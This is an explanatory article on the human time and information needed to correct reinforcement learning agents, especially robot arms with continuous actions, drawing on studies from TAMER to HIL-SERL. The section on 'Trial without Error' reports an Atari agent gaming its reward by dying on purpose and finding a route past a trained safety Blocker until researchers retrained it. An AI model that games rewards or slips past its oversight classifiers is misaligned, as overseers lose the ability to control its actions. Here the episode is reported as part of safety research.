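# Why human correction of reinforcement learning agents scales poorly to large or continuous action spaces

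## What does it mean for a person to correct a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. In the standard setup, a designer writes the reward rule in advance, and nobody has to supervise the agent while it practises. This setup does not suit many tasks, because the goal may be hard to put into a formula, or unsupervised practice may take too long or break something. Researchers have therefore involved people in training to stop the agent, steer it or judge what it did.

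Human attention limits how much correction an agent can receive. It tends to run short when the agent chooses among very many actions or sets many continuous quantities at once, as a robot with many joints does. It is hard to tell how much of this shortage comes from the action space itself, because tasks with many possible actions also tend to be long, varied and slow to learn.

### A robot arm and a plug

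In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), a robot arm had to push a plug into a socket. Errors of about a millimetre were enough to make insertion fail consistently, and the arm also had to press hard enough to overcome friction at the socket.

At each step, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation, which here consists of camera images and the gripper's position, speed and contact forces. (Strictly, the sensors provide an observation, which may leave out part of the true state.) The agent then picks an action, the arm moves, and the next state arrives. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The reward is a number that scores a step. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues,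 2024) uses a simple reward, which a trained classifier sets to a positive value when the task is complete and to zero at every other step. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. In the peg-insertion experiments of *RLIF* (2023), which are similar to the plug task, the agent sent ten commands a second and an episode lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds.

Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. For an episode of $H$ steps, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the return as

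$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $\tau$ is the whole sequence, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come late. With the plain reward above, every term is zero until the plug is in. An agent that has never yet succeeded has nothing to go on, and human help can fill that gap.

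The action space is the set of all actions the agent can choose from at a step. An agent playing an Atari game has at most eighteen actions, each a combination of joystick direction and button. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes plug and USB insertion, the robot arm's action is a small change in the position and orientation of its end. Six numbers describe this change, three for position and three for rotation, and a gripper command would add a seventh. Each number is one action dimension. The position and rotation numbers can take any value within their limits, so the arm's possible actions can't be listed.

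A robot's action dimensions can differ from its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can move. The arm in the 2019 connector experiments had seven degrees of freedom, but the agent commanded only the movement of the tip and left the joints to a conventional controller. The action space therefore depends partly on the designer's choices. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot, whose actions could be motor commands to each joint or whole moves such as picking up an object. Designers can also enlarge the space by having the policy plan several steps at once. The two-armed robot in *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has 14 action dimensions, and its policy plans 50 steps at a time, so each plan contains 700 numbers.

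A language model's action is to choose the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed list that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. It repeats this choice for every token of an answer. Its action space is therefore very large but discrete, unlike the arm's. For the arm, moving 2.0 mm to the right is nearly the same action as moving 2.1 mm, so a correction to one gives some information about the other. Two tokens that are next to each other in the vocabulary may have nothing in common.

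### Five ways to correct the arm

Suppose a person is watching a policy two seconds into an episode. The plug is pressing against the face of the socket, two millimetres too far to the left, and the policy keeps pushing forward.

A person can intervene by blocking the agent's action or taking control while it is running. The usual tool is a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists to move the arm in all six directions. In *RLIF*, touching the knob took control from the agent and letting go returned it. The person can therefore grasp the knob, back the plug off, slide it to the right, and let go. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes the same routine with a gear that gets stuck. People seem to intervene typically when something jams. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising a simulated arm tended to take over where progress had stalled. An emergency stop is the simplest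 intervention, since it stops the pushing but doesn't show the agent what to do instead. The agent can treat the person's movements as examples to copy, or it can learn from the interruption itself, as in *RLIF*, which gave a negative reward to the step just before the takeover.

An absolute correction states the action the agent should have taken, with a value for every dimension. For the jammed plug, that might be 2 mm to the right, 1 mm back and no rotation. A takeover produces a stream of absolute corrections, and *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation* (2025) uses the term for that case, where the operator fully overwrites the robot's motion. A person can also give absolute corrections without moving the arm, by going through a recording afterwards and writing down the right action for each state.

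A person who knows only that the plug should go further right can give a relative correction, which specifies the direction of the change but not its size. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) gives each action dimension its own signal $h$, which is −1, 0 or +1. The algorithm multiplies $h$ by a predefined constant $e$ and adds the result to the agent's action $a$, so the new training target is $a + h \cdot e$. Say the policy had commanded no sideways movement and $e$ is 1 mm. A "+1" for that dimension then gives a target of 1 mm to the right, which is closer but still a millimetre short. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises this family of methods for treating such targets as optimal, and proposes reading each correction as pointing to a set of acceptable actions. Usage varies here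 too, since the decaying correction in the 2025 teleoperation work does include a size. It is an offset that the operator adds to the arm's own motion and that then fades.

Evaluative feedback is simpler to give because a person can see that the plug is stuck, and press a key for "bad", without knowing how to free it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave trainers one key for good and one for bad. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, coded the signal as −1 or +1, with 0 for silence. The feedback still has to be matched to the right step, and people take time to respond. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which is two to eight steps at ten commands a second.

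With a preference comparison, the person does not intervene during this episode. Later they watch two short clips, one of the jam and one in which the plug catches the rim and then slides in, and choose the second. A reward model is a function trained on many such choices to predict how a person would judge behaviour. The agent then practises using the model's scores as its reward.

The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) divides these inputs into corrective feedback, which indicates how the agent can improve, and evaluative feedback (both scores and comparisons), which indicates how well it did. Anyone who steers or corrects the arm must work dimension by dimension, which takes far more effort for a robot with sixty action dimensions than for one with six. Pressing a key for "bad" takes the same effort for either robot, but the learner must then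 find the better action through its own exploration, and the amount of information in each signal also matters.

### From two keys to live takeovers

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in 2009. They wanted agents to learn without the hundreds or thousands of trials that autonomous learning needed, and they wanted people without programming skills to be able to teach them. A TAMER agent fits a model of the trainer's approval and picks the action the model rates highest. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Most of the autonomous methods in the comparison had learned nothing by then, though the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Knox and Stone also noted that a robot may have too many actuators for a person to control through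 a simple interface, in which case the person cannot demonstrate the task but can still judge the robot's performance. TAMER's rule of picking the highest-rated action suits Tetris, where each piece has a limited number of placements, better than it suits a robot arm with continuous actions. Arumugam and colleagues point to later variants of TAMER built for continuous actions.

DAgger came from imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert and needs no reward. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011) to address a known weakness of plain copying. One mistake can take the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and errs again. In DAgger, the learner acts using its current policy, the expert gives the right action for every state that came up, and the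 learner retrains on all the state-action pairs collected so far. These steps are then repeated. The expert was a human in their car-racing game and a planning program in Super Mario Bros.

Two different algorithms are called COACH. One is the method of relative corrections, which *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) credits to Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar in 2015, and which Pérez-Dattari and colleagues extended to deep neural networks. It addressed continuous actions, where a trainer can more easily say "more" or "less" than name a value. The other, from MacGlashan and colleagues, addressed the false assumption that people's feedback on an action doesn't depend on how the agent behaved before. They asked people online to train a virtual dog and rate each of its steps from −50 to +50. The same step received an average rating of +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly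 in the earlier episodes and −10.8 if it had behaved well, because people were rating improvement. The algorithm therefore treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than what the policy normally does.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as that of a robot with many degrees of freedom and a very non-human body. Deep reinforcement learning can also need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score by hand. With a reward model, people only had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions in simulated robotics and Atari games.

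Robot training has since returned to live human operators. Luo and colleagues trained real robot arms on tasks too hard to discover from scratch. They started with about 20 to 30 human demonstrations and let a person take over through a SpaceMouse during practice. The agent learned from both the human data and its own attempts. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, it reached near-perfect success on tasks such as assembling parts of a computer motherboard, about twice the success rate of imitation learning with the same amount of human data. Work from autumn 2026 aims to make each takeover more useful. Gu and colleagues update the policy during the working session and use no learned reward, while *UniIntervene++* (2026), whose tasks include USB insertion, aims to raise success rates with fewer human interventions.

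### What counts as human effort

Papers in this field report human effort in units that can't be converted into one another. The number of signals a person gives, the number of seconds each signal takes, and the time the person must spend watching need to be treated as separate quantities.

The total human time is easy to calculate for preference comparisons because the person watches only the clips being compared. For their simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human answers at three to five seconds each, or roughly 35 to 60 minutes.

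When a person corrects a robot by taking control of it, the share of steps they control understates how long they must supervise. Gu and colleagues trained a robot to insert a screwdriver bit into a holder, and kept 38,839 steps of data, or 21.6 minutes at 30 steps a second. People controlled 1,432 of those steps, or about 48 seconds, for an intervention rate of 3.7%. But someone had to be ready to step in for all 21.6 minutes, as well as during the unsuccessful episodes, which the system discarded. The full session, including resets, took just under an hour. *UniIntervene++* also measures intervention as the share of steps under human control. A lower share means less steering, but it doesn't mean the robot can train without a supervisor, and Gu and colleagues list the need for one among their system's limitations.

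The number of signals depends on how they are counted, since one hand movement may span dozens of steps and can count as one correction or as dozens. The time per signal depends on the type of input. A keypress takes an instant, but an operator who overrides the arm's motion must also move the robot by hand to a position from which it can continue, according to the 2025 teleoperation work.

### Many actions, many states, many steps

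The plug task can become harder in several ways, only one of which enlarges the action space. Adding a second arm doubles the number of values to set at each step. Keeping one arm but varying the sockets, lighting and starting positions enlarges the state space, so the person still corrects six numbers, but in many more kinds of situation. Having the robot also fetch the plug, route the cable and close the cover lengthens the episode from 50 steps to thousands. Each action is still six numbers, but the person has more to watch and small errors have more time to compound.

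In practice, these changes tend to occur together. A second arm usually comes with extra cameras and longer jobs, and Luo and colleagues describe their own tasks as various combinations of complicated dynamics, many-dimensional states and actions, and long horizons. If a two-armed task takes more human hours than a one-armed task, that alone does not show that the added action dimensions were the reason.

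The speed at which an agent acts also affects how easily a person can correct it. Knox and Stone used two test problems, Tetris and Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, the agent rocks a car back and forth until it gets up a hill, and the state is only two numbers. Tetris has a much larger state space and many more actions, but Mountain Car was harder to label because it ran faster. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, so trainers could not judge single actions, while Tetris moved at less than one action per second and trainers could easily judge each placement.

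Some evidence suggests that the size of the action space affects which kind of feedback people prefer to give. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Jain and others that compared ranking a robot's proposed movements with adjusting them slightly by hand. People usually preferred to rank when the action space was large and to adjust when the task was complex. These preferences don't show how many hours either method would take.

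## How much human time does watching and correcting an agent take?

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was probably the first careful estimate of how much human time intervention takes. Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without ever causing a catastrophe, meaning anything its overseer would find unacceptable even at the start of training. An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, so someone else has to stop the mistake in time. They had a person do this in three Atari games, then estimated how much human time the same procedure would take elsewhere.

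### Four and a half hours of Atari

At each step, the person saw the state of the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action would lead to a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the usual reward. The system stored every state, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. Once the Blocker did well on examples held back from its training, it replaced the person.

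The person watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. Two of the researchers did the watching. The agent then trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with only the Blocker overseeing it.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. An overseer can prevent all of these at the last moment without playing the game well. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

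Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The first Road Runner Blocker had done much worse. In this game an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to stop this because that position looked different from the rest of the game. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers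 spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate dropped from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The repair took little human time, but a person had to notice the problem long after the human part of the job was supposed to be over.

Saunders and colleagues also tried punishing the agents heavily for catastrophes instead of watching them indefinitely, but the agents never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its network kept changing, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. Without a reliable Blocker, a person therefore has to keep watching for as long as the agent keeps learning.

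### Working out the cost

The human time $C$ is the time a person needs per observation, $t_{\text{human}}$, multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are safe, and the Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, $N_{\text{cat}}$, to learn from. If the person sees on average $\rho$ observations for each catastrophic one, the total is $\rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$, and so

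$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

For Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. The total human time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to process an observation, so faster watching could cut the Pong figure by a factor of eight at most. $N_{\text{cat}}$ was already small because the rule was simple. $\rho$, however, can grow much larger. It was only 166 because a beginner agent kept steering the paddle into the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay out, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, teaching the classifier this one rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds.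 That is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or some 330 eight-hour working days.

An agent that learns quickly can therefore take more human time, since it stops making mistakes before the person has collected enough of them. An agent that learns slowly also takes a lot of human time, because the person has to watch more frames. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off ledges. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching them would take at least a year. At 0.8 seconds a frame, the rate for Pong, it would take two and a half years without a break.

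Blocking can also make the missing examples rarer. When the overseer stopped the Space Invaders agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it was safe from penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the overseer had nothing to label there. The researchers estimated that waiting for those examples would have taken 70 hours. They avoided the wait by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right of the screen.

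### Where the number of actions matters

All of this human time was spent on tasks with only a few possible actions. Pong's paddle can only go up, go down or stay where it is, and none of the three terms in the formula measures the number of available actions. A large action space therefore can't be the only reason that human oversight takes so much time. In these examples, it took so long because mistakes were rare and exploration was slow.

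A larger action space could still raise $N_{\text{cat}}$, because if there are more ways to do harm, the classifier needs examples of more of them. Road Runner gives some indirect support for this, because its deaths were more varied than the catastrophes in the other games and 4.5 hours of labels were not enough. But this variety came from the situations on the screen, and the experiments did not vary the number of actions. The Atari Blocker received the proposed action as one entry on a short list, alongside the image. A Blocker for a robot arm would have to learn which ranges of six or seven numbers are dangerous in each state. Nearby actions usually have similar effects, so the number of examples need not grow as fast as the number of possible actions. Random movements in a larger space might also do harm more often, which would lower $\rho$ and make the catastrophes quicker to collect.

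Continuous actions cause a more definite problem after the Blocker rejects an action, because another action must replace it. Saunders and colleagues chose the replacement differently in each game. In Pong, it was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action with the firing removed. In Road Runner, the agent chose again until the Blocker accepted its action, and the researchers always left at least one action available. These methods need a short list of actions, but a robot arm has no list to work through, and no single movement is safe everywhere.

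Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Look Before You Leap* and used a planner instead. Their system learns a model of how the environment responds, tries out sequences of actions in that model, and picks one that makes progress while avoiding danger. To compare their method with that of Saunders and colleagues on continuous tasks, they had to give both methods the same planner. The overseer still only judges yes or no, so continuous actions need not take more of the human's time. But the planner depends on a good enough model, and without one, a person has to take the controls and supply the replacement action.

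### Training a robot arm with a person on hand

Luo and colleagues built a robot system called HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), in which a person watches the robot and corrects it. Later work often uses HIL-SERL as a baseline.

Before training, the operator moves the arm with a hand controller to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure for the classifier that sets the reward, which usually takes around five minutes. The operator then records the 20 to 30 demonstrations. During practice, one program drives the robot with the latest policy at ten commands a second, while another keeps retraining that policy. The second program draws half of each batch from a store of human data and half from a store of all practice data. Steps the operator controls during practice go into both stores, while the policy's own steps go only into the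 practice store. A few minutes of human control can therefore strongly influence what the policy learns. Interventions are long at first, and become shorter and rarer as the policy improves.

Luo and colleagues trained policies for tasks with three, six and twelve continuous action dimensions, some with an added gripper command, so their results offer a rough check on whether tasks with more dimensions take more hours. Every policy in the table succeeded in all 100 of its test trials.

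| Continuous action dimensions | Tasks and hours of training | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (one arm) | Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower 1.25; flipping an object in a pan 1 | 1.1 hours |
| 6 (one arm) | Inserting a memory card 1.5; fitting a solid-state drive 1; picking up and plugging in a USB cable 2.5; clipping a cable 1.25 | 1.6 hours |
| 12 (two arms) | Shelf side panels 2 and 1.75; shelf top 1; car dashboard 2; handing over an object 2.5; timing belt 6 | 2.5 hours |

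The average time rises with the number of action dimensions, but the ranges overlap considerably. The shelf-top task, with twelve dimensions, took as long as the pan flip, with three. The two-arm tasks average less than two hours if we exclude the timing belt, a flexible loop that deforms unpredictably. The table is consistent with action dimensions having a modest effect, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to establish one.

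A stronger hint comes from a test in which Luo and colleagues replaced the live corrections with 200 demonstrations. Success stayed at 100% for flipping the object (three action dimensions), fell to 48% for the memory card (six) and was zero for the dashboard (twelve). These results fit the idea that larger action spaces make human help more necessary, but the test covered only three tasks, and the dashboard also needs two arms to grasp, lift, rotate and align a part together. Luo and colleagues cite theoretical results in which the number of samples needed to learn grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task. They treat human help as a way to keep that number practical on a real robot.

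The Jenga task shows that a small action space doesn't guarantee easy correction. The robot sets only three numbers per step, but an episode lasts at most two seconds and the whip moves very fast. Luo and colleagues considered live corrections impractical and used 30 demonstrations instead, with a person judging the result after each attempt. Saunders and colleagues had already said that their own method only works if the environment moves slowly enough for a person to step in.

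Training the twelve policies, each from scratch, took 23.75 hours in total. The training runs recorded about 438,000 steps, or roughly 12 hours of robot motion at ten steps per second. The remaining time went to things like resets, planned stops and computation, and a person did the resets for several tasks.

The formula for human time changes slightly for this kind of training. An operator beside a robot watches without labeling each step, and the number of steps they watch depends on how many it takes to train the policy, rather than on how many catastrophes it takes to train a classifier. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the limit Saunders and colleagues assumed for human perception. Supervision therefore takes about 0.1 seconds times the number of steps, plus resets and pauses. If a larger action space slows learning, the human's hours increase in proportion to the extra steps, even if each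 correction is no harder to give.

### Time in control and time on watch

Luo and colleagues report that the intervention rate eventually fell to zero, but this doesn't show how much steering a whole training run takes. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of that amount for HIL-SERL on five tasks, over three training runs. *UniIntervene++*, a later paper from the same group, reports a second set of measurements on the same model of arm.

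| Task | HIL-SERL intervention rate, Deng and colleagues | HIL-SERL intervention rate, *UniIntervene++* |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up an eggplant | 28.7% | – |
| Inserting a memory card | 32.3% | – |
| Inserting a tube | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5% | 63.1% |
| Folding a towel | 49.8% | 76.6% |
| Moving a ring | – | 39.2% |
| Inserting a USB plug | – | 51.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 54.0% |

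Human and autonomous steps last equally long in these systems, so the share of steps under human control equals the share of robot time under human control, as *Res-HIL* (2026) also notes for its own comparison. In a run with one hour of robot motion, the 34.3% average means the person steers for about 20.6 minutes, with a range of roughly 17 to 30 minutes across the five tasks. They still have to watch for the other 39 minutes or so, because they don't know when the policy will next get stuck. An hour of robot motion therefore takes at least an hour of human time, whatever the intervention rate.

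The action space doesn't explain the differences between these tasks. Deng and colleagues used the same arm and the same seven-number action throughout, yet folding the towel took far more human steering than picking up the eggplant. They attribute this to the cloth, which deforms in ways that require frequent corrections.

The rates also vary for the same method. The second set is higher on all three shared tasks and about double for the whiteboard, where a 54.0% average means the person steers for 32 minutes of every hour. *UniIntervene++* gives no reason for the difference. Its runs may have been shorter, which would raise the average because the rate falls as the policy improves. Its operator may also have stepped in sooner. Both papers also present HIL-SERL as the baseline for a new method that is meant to need less help. For tasks like these, a third to a half of the robot's time is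 a reasonable but rough estimate.

Some methods have much lower rates. *UniIntervene++* reports an average of 0.77% for its own system, which still keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. The same paper describes earlier systems as needing a skilled operator to monitor training continuously. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* argues that constant vigilance limits the length and scale of such training, because people get tired and their time is expensive.

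HIL-SERL's short training times also depended on narrow starting conditions. Luo and colleagues varied the starting positions by a few centimetres at most in nearly all tasks, and they acknowledge not testing extensive variation. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) let objects move by up to 30 centimetres along each axis and placed no limits on the arm's rotation. The arm still had six continuous action dimensions, but HIL-SERL needed more time to explore, and it never hung a decorative knot on a hook without help. A rival method that used the same training time hung the knot reliably without help after an hour.

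In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of starting positions more cleanly in simulation. With human interventions available in both cases, HIL-SERL reached 94% success on a task with a narrow range of starting positions and 2% with a broad range. They also found that watching becomes less productive as a policy gets better. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. An operator who samples all positions evenly will spend most of the session watching the robot do what it can already do, much as the overseer of a Pong agent does once the agent has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone.

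## How much does one piece of feedback say when actions are continuous?

The time a person spends correcting an agent depends partly on how much the agent learns from each signal, which can be measured in bits. The answer to a yes/no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, because it halves the number of remaining possibilities. Long tasks and varied states would complicate the count, so this example uses a single state, the moment when the plug is stuck against the socket, and assumes that exactly one action is right.

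### Counting bits at one state

An agent with six buttons has to find the right one among six possibilities, which takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. A robot arm with a gripper sets seven numbers. Suppose each number must be right to within 1% of its range, so that every dimension has 100 distinguishable values. An agent with $d$ action dimensions then has $100^d$ distinguishable actions, and finding the right one takes

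$$\log_2(100^d) = d \times \log_2(100) \approx 6.64 \times d \ \text{bits}$$

This comes to about 47 bits for the arm and 372 bits for a robot with 56 action dimensions. The number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the information needed to pick one grows only linearly.

A yes/no answer gives at most one bit, so a person would need at least 47 answers to specify one of the arm's 100 trillion distinguishable actions. Even then, each question would have to split the remaining possibilities evenly, such as "Is the sideways movement in the upper half of its range?" A trainer who rates actions as good or bad gives much less useful answers, because each rating only tells the agent whether one particular action was right. With six buttons this works well enough, since after five "bad" ratings the sixth button must be right. But each "bad" rating eliminates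 only one of the arm's actions, so an agent that tried them in random order would need about 50 trillion ratings on average, or 1.6 million years at one rating per second.

A relative correction is more useful because it tells the agent which way to move in every dimension at once. If the agent tries the middle of each remaining range and the person answers "more" or "less", every range halves. Since $2^7 = 128$, seven rounds narrow each range to less than a hundredth of its original width, regardless of the number of dimensions. An absolute correction needs only one round.

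| Signal | Rounds | Answers or values the person gives, 7 dimensions | The same, 56 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers to ideal questions | about 47 (or 372 for 56 dimensions) | about 47 | about 372 |
| "More" or "less" in every dimension | 7 | 49 | 392 |
| Absolute correction | 1 | 7 | 56 |

Richer signals therefore reduce the number of rounds by making the person handle every dimension in each round. The "more or less" method takes slightly more answers in total than the ideal yes/no questions, and the absolute correction takes fewer only because each value has to be precise. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a general trade-off between how rich feedback is and how efficiently people can give it, and notes that corrections take relatively high effort and depend on the person's skill. The count also assumes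 that a person can judge all 56 dimensions at once, which is doubtful.

### Why the real number may be higher or lower

Wrong answers raise the number of signals needed. If a trainer's yes/no answers are right 75% of the time, each one carries at most 0.19 bits, so it takes at least five to match one perfect answer. At 60% accuracy, it takes about 34. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz tested these error rates on a simulated two-joint arm in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (2021), using a program to give good/bad feedback. When the feedback was always right, the area under their method's learning curve was 16% larger than for an agent without feedback. At 75% accuracy, the gain was 4%, which was not statistically significant. At 60%, a version of TAMER they used for comparison did 6% worse than the agent without feedback.

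Tolerance for error reduces the number of bits needed. If precision to within 10% of the range is enough, each dimension needs 3.3 bits and the whole arm needs about 23. Some dimensions may not matter at all in a given state. The gripper, for example, only has to stay closed while the arm frees the plug.

The action dimensions may also depend on one another. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) reports that human corrections change several joints in a coordinated way. Its system therefore extracts a small set of directions from the corrections and learns only how far to move along each. If three directions were enough, the count would be about 20 bits, however many joints the robot had.

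How much a learner can infer from a piece of feedback also depends on what it already knows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) measured how informative different types of feedback were about the reward in eight small grid worlds. Demonstrations were most informative at the start but soon added little, while comparisons became the better choice later, for fine-tuning. Because the actions in a grid world are discrete, these experiments don't test the effect of the number of action dimensions.

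Finally, it would be impractical for a person to give this much feedback in every state. A neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar ones, which makes it possible to train a policy with a few hundred corrections.

### Why "bad" gives no direction

A policy for continuous actions often produces an average action, $\mu$, and tries actions scattered randomly around it. Van Hasselt, in *Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, gives the mathematics for a Gaussian policy, one whose actions follow a bell curve. If the spread $\sigma$ is the same in every dimension and the feedback $f$ is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", the resulting update moves the average by an amount proportional to

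$$f \times \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is the action the agent tried. "Good" pulls the average towards that action and "bad" pushes it away.

Suppose the policy's average action has no sideways movement, and the correct action is 2 mm to the right. The agent tries 0.5 mm to the right. The plug stays stuck, the trainer presses "bad", and the policy moves left, away from the correct action. Next the agent tries 0.5 mm to the left, the trainer presses "bad" again, and the policy moves back right. If every attempt gets the same rating, the updates cancel out on average, whether the action has one dimension or 56.

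The trainer can avoid this by rating whether each action is an improvement. A move of 0.5 mm to the right then earns a "good" because it is better than what the policy usually does, and both attempts push the policy to the right. MacGlashan and colleagues built their version of COACH around this kind of feedback, and point out that it gives the learner a direction to follow even when the set of possible policies is continuous. But the trainer has to notice when a bad attempt is slightly better than usual, and rate it before the agent moves on.

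More dimensions also make each of these ratings less useful. A rating can only move the policy along the line of the random variation the agent tried. On average, the share of a small random movement in $d$ dimensions that lies along the line to the right action is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or roughly 30% in seven dimensions and 11% in 56. The trainer therefore has to rate more attempts, though each rating still takes only one key press.

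### When picking the best action becomes a search

TAMER, the 2009 method from Knox and Stone, uses good/bad ratings differently, by always picking the action with the highest predicted rating. In symbols, with $\hat{H}(s, a)$ for the predicted rating of action $a$ in state $s$:

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s, a)$$

This rule also makes the agent explore. If the trainer keeps giving a bad action low ratings, its predicted rating eventually drops below that of another action, and the agent tries that one.

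Choosing an action and exploring alternatives both depend on having a short list of actions, such as the possible placements of a Tetris piece. Checking all 100 trillion distinguishable actions of the seven-dimensional arm at a million per second would take about three years for a single step. As Van Hasselt explains, even with a good estimate of every action's value, it isn't easy to find the best of infinitely many actions quickly. Exploration also suffers, because after a "bad", the action with the next-highest prediction may be almost identical to the last one, or so different that the model has no data about it.

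One way to avoid the search is to replace the continuous action space with a fixed list of actions. Wei and colleagues gave their neural network a separate output for each action and reduced the two-joint arm to five actions. The arm could do nothing, or turn one of its two joints clockwise or anticlockwise. The same scheme would give a seven-joint arm only 15 actions, but the arm could move only one joint at a time. Allowing every combination of clockwise, anticlockwise and still would give 2,187 actions for seven joints and about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for 56, and each joint would still have only one speed.

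Another way to choose an action is to train a second network, called an actor, to produce a good one directly, as later versions of TAMER for continuous actions do. Gradual training replaces the search at every step, which makes the computation manageable, but each rating contains no more information than before.

Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022), in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, added a source of information that doesn't come from the trainer. Their method, CAIR (Continuous Action-space Interactive Reinforcement learning), trains two policies side by side. One learns from good/bad feedback and the other from the task's own reward. The agent's average action is a weighted mix of the two:

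$$\mu = w \, \mu_{\text{teach}} + (1 - w) \, \mu_{\text{env}}$$

The weight $w$ on the feedback policy rises as the two policies differ more, up to a fixed limit. The trainer can therefore steer the agent roughly towards the right behaviour, and the agent uses the reward to make that behaviour precise.

CAIR reached 50% success in about 25 minutes on a simulated task where a robot had to push a ball to one of four corners. The teacher was a simple program that approved whenever the robot pushed the ball. Sheidlower and colleagues had to discretise the actions to run a deep-learning version of TAMER on the same task. CAIR eventually overtook TAMER even when TAMER had a perfect teacher that rated every step, which no person could do at normal speed. With a more realistic teacher, TAMER did little better than random.

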